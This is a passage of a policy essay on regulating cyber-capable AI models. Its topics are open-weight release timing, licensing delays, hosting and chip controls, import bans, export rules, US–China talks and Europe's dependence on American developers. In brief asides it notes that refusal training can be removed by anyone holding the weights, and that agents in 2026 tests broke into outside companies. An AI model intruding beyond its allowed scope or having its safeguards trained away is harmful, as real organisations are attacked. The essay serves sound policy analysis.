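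Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the model, so anyone with the weights can train the refusal away. If the developer removes this material instead, an attacker has to put the knowledge back, but material on hacking is easy to find and the attacker could use it for further training. The small drop in the score also suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill at reading and writing code, which a developer cannot remove without making the model much less useful.

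Moonshot is the only company that could have delayed publication, and China's is the only government with direct power over Moonshot. Moonshot published the weights 12 days after it began offering the model as a service, and had waited 11 days with Kimi K3. That gave British and American testers enough time to publish their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Twelve days would not have been enough for the European Commission to evaluate the model and then follow its ordinary procedure, because the developer's ten working days to respond would have run past the publication date.

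Critics of licensing argue that if open-weight models soon catch up, restricting closed ones only buys time. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber ability. The time that a restriction buys is roughly

T = min(R, L)

where R is how long the restriction keeps attackers from using a closed model and L is how long an open-weight model takes to match it. A two-month review therefore buys two months, and even a permanent ban buys only six or seven.

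That time can be valuable if defenders get the model first. If they fix 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about 28 per cent of the original flaws after two months and about 65 per cent after six and a half months. They may fix far fewer if the restriction also keeps the model from them, and the delay then achieves little. The critics are right that a restriction provides only a delay, but this is a reason to combine it with early access for defenders rather than abandon it.

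The lag may already be shorter than Epoch AI estimated. A week after that estimate, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so less than five months later anyone could download a model with similar ability, at least on those ranges. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the best closed models have improved since June.

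A restriction can also change the lag. Open-weight developers may learn from a closed model by training on its answers, so keeping that model from the public could slow them. But if licensing delays the training of new American models while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lag will shrink. A law that controls who may use a finished model is therefore less likely to shrink the lag than one that delays training.

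The argument about buying time also applies only to misuse. The models that broke into outside companies during tests in 2026 were closed, and rules on how their developers contain them would be worth having even if an equally capable open-weight model already existed.

### Hosting companies and chips

The largest models need expensive hardware, even when their weights are public. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than 40 times the memory of a powerful gaming graphics card. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Most users therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can check who they are, keep logs and limit how much they use.

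Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, wrote to the US government in July on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. The association asked for safeguards on capability, users and deployment instead of restrictions on publication.

Rules for hosts could catch many ordinary criminals but would not stop an intelligence service with its own data centre. They would also do little about smaller models, which can be useful to attackers when paired with good tools. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. A rule aimed at open-weight models would also have to cover customers who only run one, and hosts abroad would have to follow similar rules, or attackers would move to them.

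Restricting access to chips is a better way to control the training of AI models than their use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Since October 2022, American export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the most advanced chips. These controls can delay the next large model but have no effect on weights that are already public.

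Their effect also weakens over time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years from now. A country cut off from the best chips can therefore still build models roughly as capable as the leaders' earlier ones, which may be enough for many cyberattacks.

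### Import bans and older export rules

Governments can also restrict domestic use of foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports from July that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others responded in a statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and argued the opposite in Washington that same week. Each side had a commercial interest, since open-weight models help sell Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services but compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

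The Commerce Department plausibly has the power to ban imports of foreign models. In June 2024 it used rules based partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. But Kaspersky's software kept sending data to the company and receiving updates from it, whereas a model that an American business runs on its own computers need not contact its developer. The business could also argue that published weights are "informational materials", which the Act protects.

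The Little Tech letter also accepts stricter requirements for government and critical infrastructure when a company in an adversary's jurisdiction operates the model, but not when an American host runs a copy. This distinction makes sense for risks such as spying through the service, but it leaves out the risk of hidden flaws or bad behavior that the developer did not intend, which an American host would import along with the weights.

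An import ban is least useful against attackers, because criminals and foreign spies would keep their copies of the model while law-abiding hospitals and security companies would stop using it.

Existing international export rules also fit open-weight models poorly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, has covered intrusion software since 2013, as has the EU's dual-use regulation. Happe and colleagues explain that security researchers objected because the rules hindered sharing information about flaws across borders, and that members later narrowed the rules. The rules cover tools specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software, which a general-purpose model is not. They also generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, and China is not a member of the arrangement.

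### Talks between the United States and China

Since the most capable models come from the United States and China, an agreement between the two could do more than either country's import rules. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China wrote in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

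None of this restricts a model yet. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an American attack. A quick message that identified the developer and confirmed that it had stopped the agents could prevent retaliation. Officials in either country could send one only after the developer told them about the incident, so the channel depends on domestic reporting duties that neither country has fully developed.

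The two governments could also agree to require developers to let officials test the most capable models before publishing their weights. This rule would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because anyone can see when weights are published. The two countries would still have to agree on a test without revealing their best attack methods, and developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, would have to follow the same rule. China might also be reluctant to slow its companies' open-weight releases, which win them users abroad.

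### Countries that depend on foreign models

For countries without a frontier developer, losing access to a model may be as dangerous as an attacker using it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June 2026 directive proved a foreign government can revoke it within days. France's president warned afterwards that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Attackers can keep using open-weight models or stolen accounts, so a country may lose its best defensive tools without becoming any safer.

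The United States can also restore access selectively. In June it first exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that countries may have to accept conditions for access, such as limits on technological cooperation with China, and cite the United Arab Emirates as a country that has accepted such terms. They compare the situation with satellite navigation. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because Washington might deny it access to GPS.

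Most countries cannot copy that solution. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain has committed £2 billion to public computing, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They recommend something more modest:

- Critical services should use at least two independent suppliers and keep an open-weight model as a fallback.
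- They should store the weights themselves, have enough hardware to run them, and regularly practise switching over.
- Governments should negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance notice, exemptions for allies and remedies for lost access.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic facilities for running such models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They admit that they are generalising from one episode, which ended within weeks, and that American companies have strong commercial reasons to keep selling abroad. Their advice still holds even if the June directive was an exception, because a supplier's bankruptcy or a long technical failure would cause the same problem.

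The advice to keep open-weight models as a backup conflicts with the case for restricting them. No government can switch these models off, which protects a hospital that relies on one but also makes them dangerous in an attacker's hands. A country that bans them makes its own services more dependent on foreign companies, while a country that relies on them has a reason to oppose international limits on publication. Testing models before publication would avoid part of this conflict, because countries could still keep the models that pass.

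Dependence on American developers also weakens the European Union's strongest legal power, which is to order a model's withdrawal. If the Commission told an American developer to withdraw a cyber-capable model, European defenders would lose it too, and many attackers could switch to an open-weight one. The Commission is working with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on a plan for deciding which European organisations should get access to advanced models and on what terms. Europe has little control over that access at present, and ENISA's own access to Mythos depended on an offer from Anthropic.
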